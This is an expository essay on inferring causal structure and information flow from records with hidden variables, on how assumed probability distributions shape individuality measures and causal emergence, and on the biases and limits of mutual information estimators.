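Recording more variables and conditioning on all of them can help or hurt, depending on how each variable is causally related to the others. Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, set out the standard rule. Conditioning on a common cause, or on an intermediate step between two variables, blocks the connection that runs through it. Conditioning on a common effect, or on something it influences, opens a connection that was otherwise blocked. Blocking a connection can also be a mistake, because it can hide a real influence, such as the ant's influence on its own later path through a scent trail.

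Because effects come after their causes, an observer who conditions only on the past avoids conditioning on a common effect of X and the Y they are trying to predict. But X and Y may have hidden causes that share an earlier effect, and conditioning on that effect can produce false flow. Suppose U and V are independent hidden streams of random bits. U reaches X after one step, V reaches Y after two, and after one step Z records whether U and V differed. X and Y are independent, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero. An observer who also conditions on Z, however, can infer U from X, and then V from U and Z. Since V determines Y's next state, the measured flow from X to Y becomes 1 bit.

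The table compares this case with the earlier ones. In each row, Z is the extra variable. It is the common driver in the top row and the severity of the illness in the second.

| How the variables are related | Flow from X to Y (bits) | Flow once Z's history is known (bits) | Does changing X change Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z drives X, then Y | 1 | 0 | No |
| Z affects the dose X and the outcome Y | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
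| Y′ = X XOR Z | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Z is a common effect of the hidden causes of X and Y | 0 | 1 | No |

The systems in the bottom two rows have the same measured flows, and their complete records are also statistically identical, because in both systems, X and Z are independent random bits and Y's next state is X XOR Z. No amount of observational data on these three variables can show whether X influences Y, but an experimenter who set X could find out almost immediately.

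### Methods that can answer "undetermined"

Some methods for inferring causes from records allow for unmeasured variables. Many are based on the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm, which works roughly as follows.

1. It links every pair of measured variables, treating the same variable at different times as different variables.

2. It deletes a link if the pair are independent, either by themselves or given some set of the other variables.

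3. It uses the pattern of deletions, together with the order of events in time, to mark the ends of the remaining links.

An arrow from X to Y means that X is a cause of Y, perhaps through other variables. A two-headed arrow means that neither causes the other and they share a hidden common cause. A circle at one end means that the record does not determine whether that end has an arrowhead.

For the hidden stream of random bits, the algorithm links X to Y's next state. Time order rules out an influence from that later state back to X, but the observer can't tell from this record whether X causes Y or only shares a cause with it, so the algorithm correctly marks the end of the link at X with a circle. Measuring one more variable could settle the matter. If X influenced Y, a variable that affects X should also influence Y through X. If the observer finds that such a variable is independent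 of Y, the link between X and Y must come from a hidden cause, and the algorithm draws a two-headed arrow. In a series with memory, X's own past can serve as this variable.

A boundary search could use these marks. It could count a one-way arrow, but not a two-headed one, as a reason to merge two variables, and report the boundary as undetermined where it meets a circle.

*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) describes two versions of FCI for time series. tsFCI uses time order and the assumption that the causal rules stay the same to limit the tests and mark more link ends. SVAR-FCI also uses that assumption to delete more links. Neither restricts the form of the influences or the arrangement of the hidden causes. Both rely on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the causal structure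 requires it. The drug example violates this assumption because two influences cancel. The XOR example violates it too. Every pair of variables in that record is independent, so the algorithm would delete all the links.

Gerhardus and Runge found that SVAR-FCI misses many real links between variables that depend strongly on their own pasts, because this dependence obscures the variation they share. Their algorithm, LPCMCI, looks for probable causes early and accounts for them in later tests. They proved that it gives the correct marks at the ends of links if its assumptions hold and every independence test is right. They tested it on simulated linear systems with 30% of the variables hidden and records of 500 steps. When variables depended strongly on their own pasts, LPCMCI recovered more of the correct end marks than SVAR-FCI, by over 40 percentage points for same-instant links and about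 10 for delayed ones. On discrete data it did no better, and extra rounds of its search for causes made its results worse.

They also tested the methods on three years of daily flow measurements from rivers in the upper Danube basin. Water in the Iller reaches the Danube station within about a day. The Isar joins the Danube further downstream, so the weather should be its only connection with the other two. LPCMCI always gave the Iller and the Isar a two-headed arrow, as expected. With at least one preliminary round, it also found the influence of the Iller on the Danube. But with three or four rounds it wrongly reported that the Isar influenced the Danube station, and with a looser significance threshold it made this error after only one round. SVAR-FCI left the directions undetermined at nearly every threshold.

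The observer must also decide how far back to look. Gerhardus and Runge show that when some variables are hidden, a longer time window can remove links that appear with a shorter one, even if every test is correct. They therefore treat the window's length more as a choice about the analysis than as a setting to tune, which makes it part of the observer's frame.

Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, evaluated LPCMCI separately and found it much better than random guessing but far from optimal. It did best at detecting a variable's dependence on its own past and worst at detecting delayed links between variables, the links nC is supposed to measure. More data would not remove every circle, because LPCMCI often cannot single out one causal graph even from an unlimited record (*Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control*,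 2022).

### Stronger assumptions and weaker conclusions

Geiger and colleagues get more definite answers by making stronger assumptions. They assume that the measured and hidden series together follow a linear rule in which only the previous step matters, and that there are no more hidden series than measured ones. If the noises are also independent and non-Gaussian, the measured series alone determine the true influences among them, apart from exceptional cases. The measured series then also determine which of them share a hidden driver, but not the driver's scale.

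If the noise may be Gaussian, Geiger and colleagues instead assume that the measured series do not influence the hidden ones. The measured data then narrow the influences to a finite list of candidates, though they may not identify a single one. The list has at most 2 entries for one measured series, 6 for two and 184,756 for ten.

Geiger and colleagues simulated systems with two measured series and one hidden one. In long records, their method for non-Gaussian noise had a negligible error, while ordinary Granger analysis still had a substantially larger one. Their method for the other case needed at least 1,000 observations to give reasonable estimates, even after they had picked the better of its two answers by comparing both with the true values.

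They then took 340 months of cheese, butter and milk prices and hid the milk prices. They used a regression on all three series as the standard. Against it, their method's estimates for cheese and butter had an error of 0.075, compared with 0.066 for an ordinary regression that ignored milk. The comparison is biased towards ordinary regression because the standard was also a regression. But the data also failed a check of the method's assumptions, probably because prices depended on more than the previous month.

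Steudel and Ay assume much less and conclude less. They need only a causal graph without loops, in which each variable is independent of everything it does not influence once its direct causes are known. For n discrete variables and a chosen number c, an observer calculates

D = (1/c) × [H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)] − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

If D is positive, more than c of the variables must have a common ancestor, and the joint entropy of all such ancestors must be at least D × c/(n − c). For three identical fair bits and c = 2, D is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the common ancestors of all three have a joint entropy of at least 1 bit.

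The bound weakens quickly with noise. If each of the three bits copies a hidden bit with a 1% chance of error, the bound guarantees only 0.52 bits of common ancestry, and with a 5% chance of error it guarantees nothing. But it detects something in the XOR record that FCI misses. The entropies of X, Z and Y's next state sum to 3 bits, while their joint entropy is 2 bits, so with c = 1 at least two of them must have common ancestors with 0.5 bits of entropy or more.

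A positive D doesn't establish that there is a hidden common cause, because the theorem counts a variable as its own ancestor. For the original stream of random bits, the theorem shows that X and Y's next state have 1 bit of common ancestry, but the ancestor could be X itself. The observer would have to rule out a direct influence on other grounds, for example by measuring both at the same moment. Steudel and Ay give proofs and worked examples but don't test the bound on data, so its accuracy can't be compared with LPCMCI's.

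### Recent benchmarks

*CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods on simulated series, some of which had hidden causes. None of the methods was designed to allow for these. The methods generally performed worse as their assumptions were violated more severely. Those based on neural networks did best in most conditions, but no method was best in all of them. *Causal-Audit* (2026) summarises another benchmark, of eight methods. Those based on independence tests coped with moderate changes in the causal rules over time but deteriorated when there were hidden causes. Methods that score whole candidate graphs showed the opposite pattern.

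*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods in about 30 million trials against 33 kinds of violated assumption, including delayed and same-instant hidden causes. One method, SVAR-RFCI, is a faster relative of SVAR-FCI and allows for hidden variables. Its average error score for delayed links across all the violations was 0.52 (zero is perfect), compared with 0.42 for a Granger-style regression that ignores hidden variables. A weighted combination of several methods scored 0.36, better than any single method.

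These averages cover many problems besides hidden causes, so they don't show that SVAR-RFCI handles hidden causes badly. They also understate the error to expect from every method in practice, because Stein and colleagues chose the cut-off for accepting a link that gave the lowest error, which requires knowing the true graph. For same-instant links SVAR-RFCI scored 0.997, close to the worst of any method, largely because it leaves the directions of those links open, which counts as an error. Guessing a direction can therefore score better than correctly leaving it open when the record is not enough to determine it.

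## How the assumed probability model changes the result

An observer who has recorded every cause and knows the exact rule for getting from one state to the next still can't calculate A* without the probability of each present state. Krakauer and colleagues supply these probabilities separately from the transition rules, through the starting distribution μ.

A bit that copies itself perfectly has an A* equal to its entropy, which is 1 bit if its two states are equally common. If one of them occurs 1% of the time,

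A* = 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

The copying is equally reliable in both cases. But an observer who always predicts the common state is already right 99% of the time, so knowing the present state can improve the predictions only slightly.

Dividing A* by the entropy, as Bourrat suggests, gives 1 in both cases, but this removes the effect of the assumed probabilities only when copying is perfect. If one copy in ten is wrong, A* is 0.53 bits when the bit's present states are equally likely and 0.025 bits when one of them has a probability of 1%. Dividing by the entropy still gives different values, 0.53 and 0.31.

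### When the assumption supplies the whole number

Suppose a whole world is deterministic and reversible, so that each state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. Then

I(X′;X) = H(X′) − H(X′|X) = H(X′) = H(X)

The term H(X′|X) is zero because the present state determines the next one. H(X′) equals H(X) because the rule only moves the probabilities from one set of states to another. For any such rule, the world's self-prediction is about 10 bits if the observer assumes a thousand equally likely states, and zero if the observer is certain of the state.

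For a part of such a world, the result depends on both the rule and the assumed probabilities, and changing those probabilities can move the boundary. For example, the two bits that swap values at every step (X′ = Y and Y′ = X) can each be 0 or 1 equally often, while how often they match varies.

| How often X and Y match | A* of X alone | nC of X alone | A* of the pair | A* of the pair, per variable |
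|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

An observer who ranks systems by their average score per variable would draw the boundary around the pair if the bits match at most about 94% of the time, and around X alone if they match more often. Long-run frequencies can't show which row is right, because swapping the bits never changes how often they match, and all four distributions stay the same forever under that same rule.

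### What do the probabilities describe?

The choice is harder because people disagree about what the probabilities describe. Suppose each organism of a species belongs for life to one of two equally common types. If the probabilities describe the population, an organism's type today predicts its type tomorrow, and A* is 1 bit. If they describe one organism's history, the type never varies, so its entropy and A* are both zero. If they describe hypothetical repeated runs of the same life, A* is 1 bit when each run begins with a random type and 0 when every run begins with the same type. If they describe an observer's uncertainty, A* is 1 bit until the observer looks at the organism and 0 afterwards.

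Statisticians call a process ergodic if averages over one long history match averages over many separate runs. The process here isn't ergodic, and the trait that persists most reliably has the lowest possible score when calculated from the organism's own record. Krakauer and colleagues' model draws its starting states at random, so it fits repeated runs most naturally, but for real data they ask for "a consistent time series of measurements", which may be a single history. Researchers can repeat runs of a simulation, such as the ecosystem study, or of a language model that picks words partly at random, but not of an ant colony.

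Estimating A* from a single history is less reliable if the probabilities change along the way. Imagine a court that decides each appeal independently of the one before. It grants 90% of appeals until a new law comes in, and 10% after that. Within either period, knowing one decision doesn't help an observer predict the next, so A* is zero. But if the observer pools two equally long periods, successive decisions agree 82% of the time and A* comes out at 0.32 bits. Pooling makes the court seem to carry information from its past into its future, although only the law persisted from one decision to the next.

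After finding out when the probabilities changed, the observer could analyse each period separately. But an organism that is always growing or ageing may have no period in which the probabilities stay constant, and shorter periods provide less data for estimating them. The observer could also treat the organism as one of a population, but then someone has to decide which other organisms are similar enough to include. For an institution such as the papacy, there may be no similar institutions to include.

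### Scoring one pattern at a time

A*, A and nC are averages over every state a system might have been in. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, object to this averaging. On their reading, the 2014 version of the individuality theory lets the boundary change from one step to the next but keeps the sequence of boundaries the same in every possible history. A bacterium that swims left in one history and right in another occupies different places, so no single division of the variables can fit both.

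They score particular patterns instead. A pattern is a set of variables at chosen places and times, together with the values they took. For any way of cutting it into parts, its score is

log [ p(pattern) / ( p(part 1) × p(part 2) × … ) ]

The score is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance, and a pattern is "integrated" if its score is positive for every possible cut. This is meant to distinguish things like bacteria, which occur far less often as halves than whole, from things like rocks, which are still rocks when halved. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) later measured integration by the lowest score over all cuts, and noted that soap bubbles also have this kind of unity without being agents.

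For the copying bit whose state 1 occurs 1% of the time, the pattern "1 now and 1 next" scores log₂(0.01/0.01²) = 6.6 bits, and "0 now and 0 next" scores 0.014 bits. Their average, weighted by how often each pattern occurs, is 0.08 bits, which is A*. Scoring each pattern separately therefore shows a difference that is lost in the average. If the two states were equally common, both patterns would score 1 bit, so the assumed probabilities matter here at least as much as they did before.

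Biehl and colleagues tested a simplified version on the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that update by a fixed rule. They used a four-by-four grid with its edges joined, treated every starting arrangement as equally likely, and divided patterns only into single cells. Over three steps, a blank grid scored 4.9 and the highest-scoring pattern 85.4. They then followed a moving pattern by fixing 14 cells at each step. The best set of cells shifted with the pattern and scored 54.4. When they moved the starting arrangement down by one cell, the original set scored 39.8, but moving the set down as well brought the score back to 54.4.

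This is encouraging for anyone who wants boundaries that move, but the paper describes its results as inconclusive on whether the measure tracks structures relevant to agents. The aim was to recover well-known Game of Life patterns, but the grid was too small. The blank grid's low score is also partly due to the starting distribution, because so many arrangements die out that blank grids are common.

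The method needs a probability distribution that covers more than the history that actually happened. If an observer assigns that history a probability of 1, every pattern in it and every part of those patterns also has a probability of 1, so every score is log 1, which is zero. To say that a bacterium's parts belong together, an observer needs an account of how often they might have occurred apart.

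### Ways of fixing the distribution

Measuring the effects of interventions instead of relying on observations still requires choosing a probability distribution. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) explicitly requires an "intervention protocol", a distribution over the values that an experimenter intends to set. Bourrat accepts several options for his own causal measure, including a uniform distribution, the frequencies found in the population, and a normal range of values. He would choose among them according to what the measure is supposed to explain.

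For example, a switch might stay off once it is off, and turn itself off half the time when it is on. How well its present state predicts its next state depends on the probabilities the observer assigns to its being on or off now.

| Weights | Self-prediction (bits) |
|---|---|
| Long-run frequencies (always off) | 0 |
| Equal | 0.311 |
| Whatever gives the highest value (on 40% of the time) | 0.322 |

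Observed frequencies describe what the system does in its actual circumstances, and here it does nothing, because the switch goes off and stays off. These frequencies also change with the circumstances, which is a problem for the view that the score is a property of the system alone.

Giving every state equal weight removes that dependence. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, reports the usual justification that someone with no prior information should choose the distribution with the most entropy, which is the uniform one when there are no further constraints. But the uniform distribution depends on how the observer lists the states. If a switch is recorded as either "on" or "off", equal weights give it a probability of one half of being on. If the observer instead records "on" as two states, "bright" and "dim", that probability rises to two thirds.

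The difficulty is worse for continuous quantities without fixed limits, which have no uniform distribution, as the critics of Φ pointed out. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) therefore sets each variable to values spread evenly over an interval of length L. For the process x′ = 0.9x + noise, which has an A* of 1.20 bits at its natural frequencies, an interval of length 100 gives about 4.5 bits and one of length 200 about 5.5. Each further doubling adds roughly another bit, and nothing in the process determines L.

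The channel capacity is the highest value over all weightings, so using it removes the need to defend any one of them. But it measures what a system could carry if driven in the best possible way, which may never happen in nature. It also depends on the environment. If S′ = S XOR E, the capacity from S to S′ is 1 bit when E is always 0, 0.53 bits when E is 1 a tenth of the time, and zero when E is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So an observer who maximises over the system's states still has to choose a distribution for everything else. For a whole world that is deterministic and reversible, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of states on the list.

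### The dispute over causal emergence

The longest argument about equal weights is about how finely to describe a system, but the same issue arises for boundaries. Hoel (2016) argued that a coarse description can be more informative about causes than a fully detailed one. He and his colleagues called this causal emergence and measured it with effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when an experimenter sets every present state equally often.

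Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it never moves. If all eight states are equally likely, the effective information is 0.54 bits. If the first seven are merged into one state, the system has two states, never leaves either one, and has an effective information of 1 bit. The coarse description seems to contain causal information that the detailed one lacks.

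But the eighth state's weight has also changed, from one eighth in the detailed description to one half in the coarse one. If its weight is one eighth in both descriptions, both give 0.54 bits, and if it is one half in both, both give 1 bit. As with the coarser thermometer scale discussed earlier, merging states under a fixed distribution can't add mutual information.

Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, read the theory as claiming that scientific reductionism is false, and raised this point about mutual information. Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that the criticism reflected a misunderstanding. A later defence, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), conceded that overall effective information shows no emergence under the observed distribution. It added that some individual transitions still show emergence under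 that distribution, and that other measures of causation show it under observed, uniform and local distributions.

Critics have also questioned which states the theory merges. To intervene on a merged state, Hoel's original method averages equally over the detailed states inside it, even if they have different effects. In the two-switch example from the discussion of interventions, the first switch keeps its position, the second always turns off, and an observer records only whether at least one is on. Three settings count as "on". Two of them always stay "on" and the third always changes to "off", so the equal average gives "on" a two-thirds chance of staying on, although no single setting has that chance.

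Maximising effective information can merge states that behave quite differently. Suppose a system has three states, where the first two swap with each other 70% of the time and stay put 30%, while the third never changes. The detailed description has an effective information of 0.997 bits. Merging the first two states gives exactly 1 bit, so maximising effective information selects the merged description. If the first two stay put 29% of the time, the detailed description has 1.006 bits and is selected instead.

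The time step also matters. If each of the two states has a 25% chance of staying the same at each step, the detailed description scores higher over one step (1.04 bits against 1) and the merged one scores higher over two (1 bit against 0.95). A supporter could reasonably say that longer-term descriptions should leave out distinctions that fade with time. The preferred description would then depend on the time step, as the boundary around the swapping bits did.

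Hoel has since changed the theory. In a post announcing the new version, Hoel, in *Now published*, acknowledges that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws", particularly in its use of effective information. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starts from two simpler ideas: how reliably a cause produces its effect, and how far the effect depends on that cause instead of others. In its information-theoretic form, the new score works out as

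score = I(X′;X) / log₂ n

where n is the number of states. Effective information is this score multiplied by log₂ n, under equal weights. Hoel still recommends equal weights at each scale. Otherwise, he argues, someone assessing a light switch and a bulb would have to weight them by the number of atoms in each. But he no longer thinks the theory needs equal weights, because the gains can also appear with observed frequencies.

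The eight-state example supports his point. If the eighth state has a weight of one eighth in both descriptions, the score rises from 0.18 to 0.54 after the merger. The information stays at 0.54 bits, so the score rises only because the divisor falls from 3 bits to 1. One of Hoel's own examples has eight states in two groups of four, with movement only inside each group. If that movement is completely random, both descriptions carry 1 bit, and the score rises from 0.33 to 1.

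So the revision depends less on the distribution and more on the list of states. Suppose an observer records a perfect copying bit together with some irrelevant random bits. Ignoring the irrelevant bits raises the score from 0.5 to 1 if there is one, and from 0.1 to 1 if there are nine. Hoel could fairly answer that a good coarse description removes noise. But the size of the gain still depends partly on how much noise the observer chose to record.

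The new theory also no longer selects a single best scale. It divides credit among many scales along a path from the finest description to the coarsest, and its current version assumes one chosen path. There is no emergence if every state leads to its own unique next state. Hoel accepts this but thinks few causal models in science are like that.

### Information without probabilities

Algorithmic information measures a single history without assigning it a probability. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a given computer print x and then stop. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Doubrovinski's requirement that a short program locate an individual's later region uses the same idea.

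Two records share

K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

bits, up to small corrections. This handles one of the hard cases above. Suppose an organism carries a million-bit genome with no pattern in it, and the genome never changes. From the organism's own history, A* for the genome is zero. But a program that prints today's genome can print tomorrow's with almost no extra code, so the two records share about a million bits. That is a much better description of what the organism passes on to its future self.

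The answer depends on the computer, but only to a limited extent. For any two general-purpose computers U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every record x. The reason is that someone can write an interpreter, a program that lets U run V's programs. Adding the interpreter to V's shortest program for x gives a program for U, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction.

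A constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a million-bit genome, but it could exceed all the information in a record of 200 observations of a two-state system. The formula for shared information also contains three complexities, each of which can shift with the choice of computer. Someone could design a computer that prints one particular organism's whole history in response to a one-bit program. This is consistent with the theorem because the constant for that computer would be large. Many of the boundaries in earlier examples were decided by less than a bit per step, so their ranking from a short record may not hold for every computer.

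The constant matters less for longer records. But for a typical long record from a stationary, ergodic source, complexity per observation approaches entropy per observation, so the observer could have used ordinary probabilities instead. Algorithmic information differs most from entropy for short or changing histories, where the choice of computer can also matter most.

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. If one existed, a programmer could use it to search all possible records in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. The search program would be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a record with that complexity.

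In practice, researchers can compress a record with ordinary software and use the compressed length as an upper limit on K(x). But the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. Suppose a system scrambles a million random bits at each step with a short, reversible rule, as a cipher does. Its present and next states share nearly a million bits of information, but standard compression software would probably detect no shared information. Using this software also reintroduces probabilities, because a method that gives a record a code of L bits in effect assigns it a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ. Two observers who use different compressors therefore use different probability models and may draw different boundaries from the same record.

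## How much data the measures need

Φ may have no value for a system with memory. A*, A and nC have definite values for any system with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, but an observer may have no practical way to learn them from a limited record. Suppose a switch changes position at random about once in a million steps. Its A* is 0.99998 bits, because its present position nearly always predicts its next one. But a record of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of containing no change, and an observer who calculates A* from a record without a change gets zero.

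### Counting and its bias

The simplest estimator of mutual information counts how often each combination of states occurs and treats those frequencies as the true probabilities. When two variables are unrelated, its estimates are too high on average, because the true value is 0 and the estimates can't be negative. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins twice. There is a one in four chance that each coin lands once on heads and once on tails. The coins then either match both times or differ both times, so the estimate is 1 bit. In every other case it is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits.

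If the environment adds nothing to the prediction of the system's next state, counting overestimates nC by roughly

|S| × (|S′| − 1) × (|E| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where |S| is the number of states S can take and N is the number of observed steps. With three bits each for the system, its next state and the environment, and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.03 bits. The next table uses 100,000 steps and assumes that all states are equally likely and that the true nC is zero.

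| Bits in each variable | Possible combinations | Bias by the formula (bits) | Average nC from counting (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 14.9 | 4.2 |

The formula is still close for six bits, where the possible combinations outnumber the steps by less than three to one, but it fails when there are far more combinations than steps. For seven bits, with about 21 combinations per step, it gives 14.9 bits, although a seven-bit state can carry at most 7 bits of information.

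Counting also overestimates A* more for larger systems. Suppose every variable is a fresh random bit at each step, so that A* is zero for any system. From 1,000 steps, counting gives an A* of about 0.17 bits for four variables and 0.80 bits for five. An observer who subtracts a penalty of 0.3 bits per variable would therefore add the fifth variable, because it seems to raise A* by 0.63 bits.

Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, measured the bias in simulated series after scrambling them to remove any connection. With two symbols, three steps of history and 100 observations, estimating transfer entropy by counting gave about 35% of the highest possible value. With 1,000 observations, it gave about 5%. With 25 symbols and one step of history, the estimate was still 20% to 25% of the maximum at 10,000 observations.

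Kirkley's remedy is to subtract the number of bits needed to describe the table of counts. Anyone who uses Y's past to shorten the description of X's next state must first supply this table, which shows how the two are related. His measure is therefore negative when the table takes more bits than it saves. The subtraction works like the penalty on size in the search over partitions, except that the size of the data determines the penalty. The penalty still depends on how the table is encoded, and Kirkley chose the simplest of several published encodings.

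An older approach estimates the bias and subtracts it. Panzeri and Treves (1996) developed this method for nerve cell recordings and traced it to work by Miller in 1955. The correction helps when most combinations have occurred many times. But Paninski (2003) warned that when data are scarce, estimates are probably biased even after correction, and standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error. No estimator is unbiased for every distribution, so Paninski designed one with a guaranteed limit on its worst error. In *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, he proved that an estimator can converge on the right entropy even with somewhat fewer observations than states.

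Later work by Gregory Valiant, Paul Valiant and others put the minimum number of observations for K states at the order of K/log K in the worst case, compared with K for counting. If each of the three variables has ten bits, there are about a billion combinations, and dividing by the logarithm reduces the number of observations only about twentyfold. There is also no standard method. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) compares 18 widely used entropy estimators for discrete data alone.

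Most of these results assume independent observations, but successive moments in an organism's life depend on one another. Estimates can still be accurate despite this dependence. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) tests a counting-based estimate on a pair of series with unlimited memory and a true transfer entropy of about 0.08 bits. Across 500 simulated runs, the median estimate stayed close to the true value, and the spread narrowed as the records grew from 5,000 steps to 50,000.

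### Nearest neighbours

Counting needs a finite list of states. For continuous quantities, many researchers use the KSG estimator, which is based on distances between data points. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger present it in *Estimating Mutual Information*.

1. For each observed pair (x,y), it finds the distance to the kth nearest other pair, where k is a small number such as 3.

2. It counts how many observations lie within that distance in x alone, and how many in y alone. Call these counts n₁ and n₂.

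3. It averages log₂[kN/(n₁n₂)] over all the pairs, with a correction for small counts.

If x and y are independent, the fraction of observations that are close in both is about the product of the separate fractions, so k/N is about (n₁/N) × (n₂/N) and the logarithm is near zero. If they are related, observations that are close in x also tend to be close in y, so n₁ and n₂ are smaller and the estimate rises. Kraskov and his colleagues found in simulations that the estimate is zero for independent variables, apart from chance fluctuations, which is a considerable advantage over counting.

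KSG fails when the relation is very strong, because it treats the observations as evenly spread within each neighbourhood. If y is almost a function of x, the observations lie along a thin line, and the neighbourhoods must be smaller than the line's width for this to hold. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) proves that the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the true information. When x and y are single numbers, the minimum roughly doubles with each extra bit. This is awkward for a theory that identifies individuals by how strongly they predict themselves, because the strongest cases need the most data.

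KSG also fails when most of the variables are irrelevant. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) tested nine estimators on 40 tasks with known answers, using 10,000 observations for each. In some tasks, two pairs of variables had a correlation of 0.8 and everything else was noise, so the true information was about 1.5 bits. KSG's estimate was about 70% of that with five variables on each side, and about 10% with 25.

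This error is in the opposite direction from the bias of counting. Counting tends to show flow across a boundary where there is none, while KSG may detect almost none of a large flow when the system's environment is complicated. Two observers using these different methods on the same record could therefore disagree about whether the boundary is open or closed.

### Neural networks

Neural estimators learn to recognise which observations belong together. One of them, MINE, trains a network T to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs made by shuffling. Its estimate is

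average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

Because of the exponential, a few shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and a sample may contain none of them. Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that, under some conditions, MINE's variance grows exponentially with the true information. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) gives a lower bound on the variance of the second term in large samples. With 10,000 observations, it implies a typical error of at least 0.16 bits when the true information is 7 bits, and at least 1.8 bits when it is 14.

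InfoNCE, another neural method, trains a network to pick the real partner of x from a group of candidates. Picking one of 256 candidates takes 8 bits, so InfoNCE's estimate can't exceed 8 bits with groups of that size, however much information x and y share. Song and Ermon also found that neural estimators failed basic checks. For example, two independent copies of a pair of variables should share twice as much information as one, but the estimates did not reliably double.

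### What recent comparisons found

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared nearest-neighbour methods, neural methods of the MINE type, and newer methods based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. They found "no universal winner". When the data had few dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the MINE-type methods and needed less computation. The diffusion methods performed best on data with many dimensions and large amounts of information, but tended to overestimate mutual information when there were few observations.

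One test used pairs of photographs in which the two pictures shared a known amount of information about their subject. A network reduced each picture to 16 numbers. The table gives the errors in bits.

| Method | Type | Error when the true value is 0 | Error when the true value is 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Nearest neighbour | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL | Nearest neighbour | 0.00 | 3.3 |
| MINE | Neural | 0.00 | 0.01 |
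| InfoNCE | Neural | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C | Diffusion | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| MINDE-J | Diffusion | 5.9 | 9.4 |

WKL's error always equalled the true value, so its estimate was apparently zero every time. An observer using WKL would have mistaken 3.3 bits of shared information for independence, while one using MINDE-J would have found nearly 6 bits between unrelated pictures.

The neural methods succeeded here on the compressed photographs but failed on the uncompressed ones. This agrees with *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), which finds neural estimates reliable when only a few underlying quantities connect the variables, the network is flexible enough to capture the connection and there are enough data. The paper reports success with images of 784 pixels and about 10,000 observations. It also says that no obtainable amount of data may be enough if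 the connection involves nearly as many quantities as there are measurements. Compression also changes the variables, so an observer who doesn't yet know what an organism exchanges with its surroundings can't be sure that the compressed record keeps it.

Estimates of mutual information can also change when an observer rescales each measurement separately, even though the true value stays the same, as the comparison of thermometers showed. Foresti and colleagues tested the estimator MINDE-C on 64 pairs of related Gaussian numbers, and it recovered about 78% of the information. When they rescaled each number to spread its values evenly between 0 and 1, it recovered about 39%. Czyż and colleagues had also found that estimates depend on the scale, even in large samples. So two observers with equivalent variables may get different estimates because their estimator treats their scales differently.

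For real data, there is usually no known answer to check an estimate against. *TENDE* (2025) introduces a diffusion method for estimating transfer entropy and applies several estimators to recordings of heartbeat and breathing, the kind of data Schreiber analysed. It reports that the established tool Tigramite consistently underestimates the flow, giving values near zero. This may be right, given how the new method performed on simulations, but the true flow between heartbeat and breathing in these recordings is unknown.

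### Limits that apply to every method

Some limits hold for any estimator, including ones nobody has invented. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that report a figure and guarantee, with 99% confidence and for every possible distribution, that the true information is at least that large. They proved that with N independent observations such a method will almost always report at most

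2 ln N + 5

in natural-logarithm units. For 10,000 observations this is about 34 bits, and for a million it is about 47.

The limit exists because N observations in which no state repeats can't show how many states the system has. It might have an enormous number, or only about N², which is already enough to make repeats unlikely. A method that must be right in both cases can't guarantee more information than the smaller number of states could carry. So if a system copies a million random bits perfectly, 10,000 observations can't guarantee more than about 34 bits of mutual information without further assumptions. The theorem also contradicts a claim in the original MINE paper that moderate samples are enough for accurate estimates, and McAllester and Stratos found the mistake in that claim's proof.

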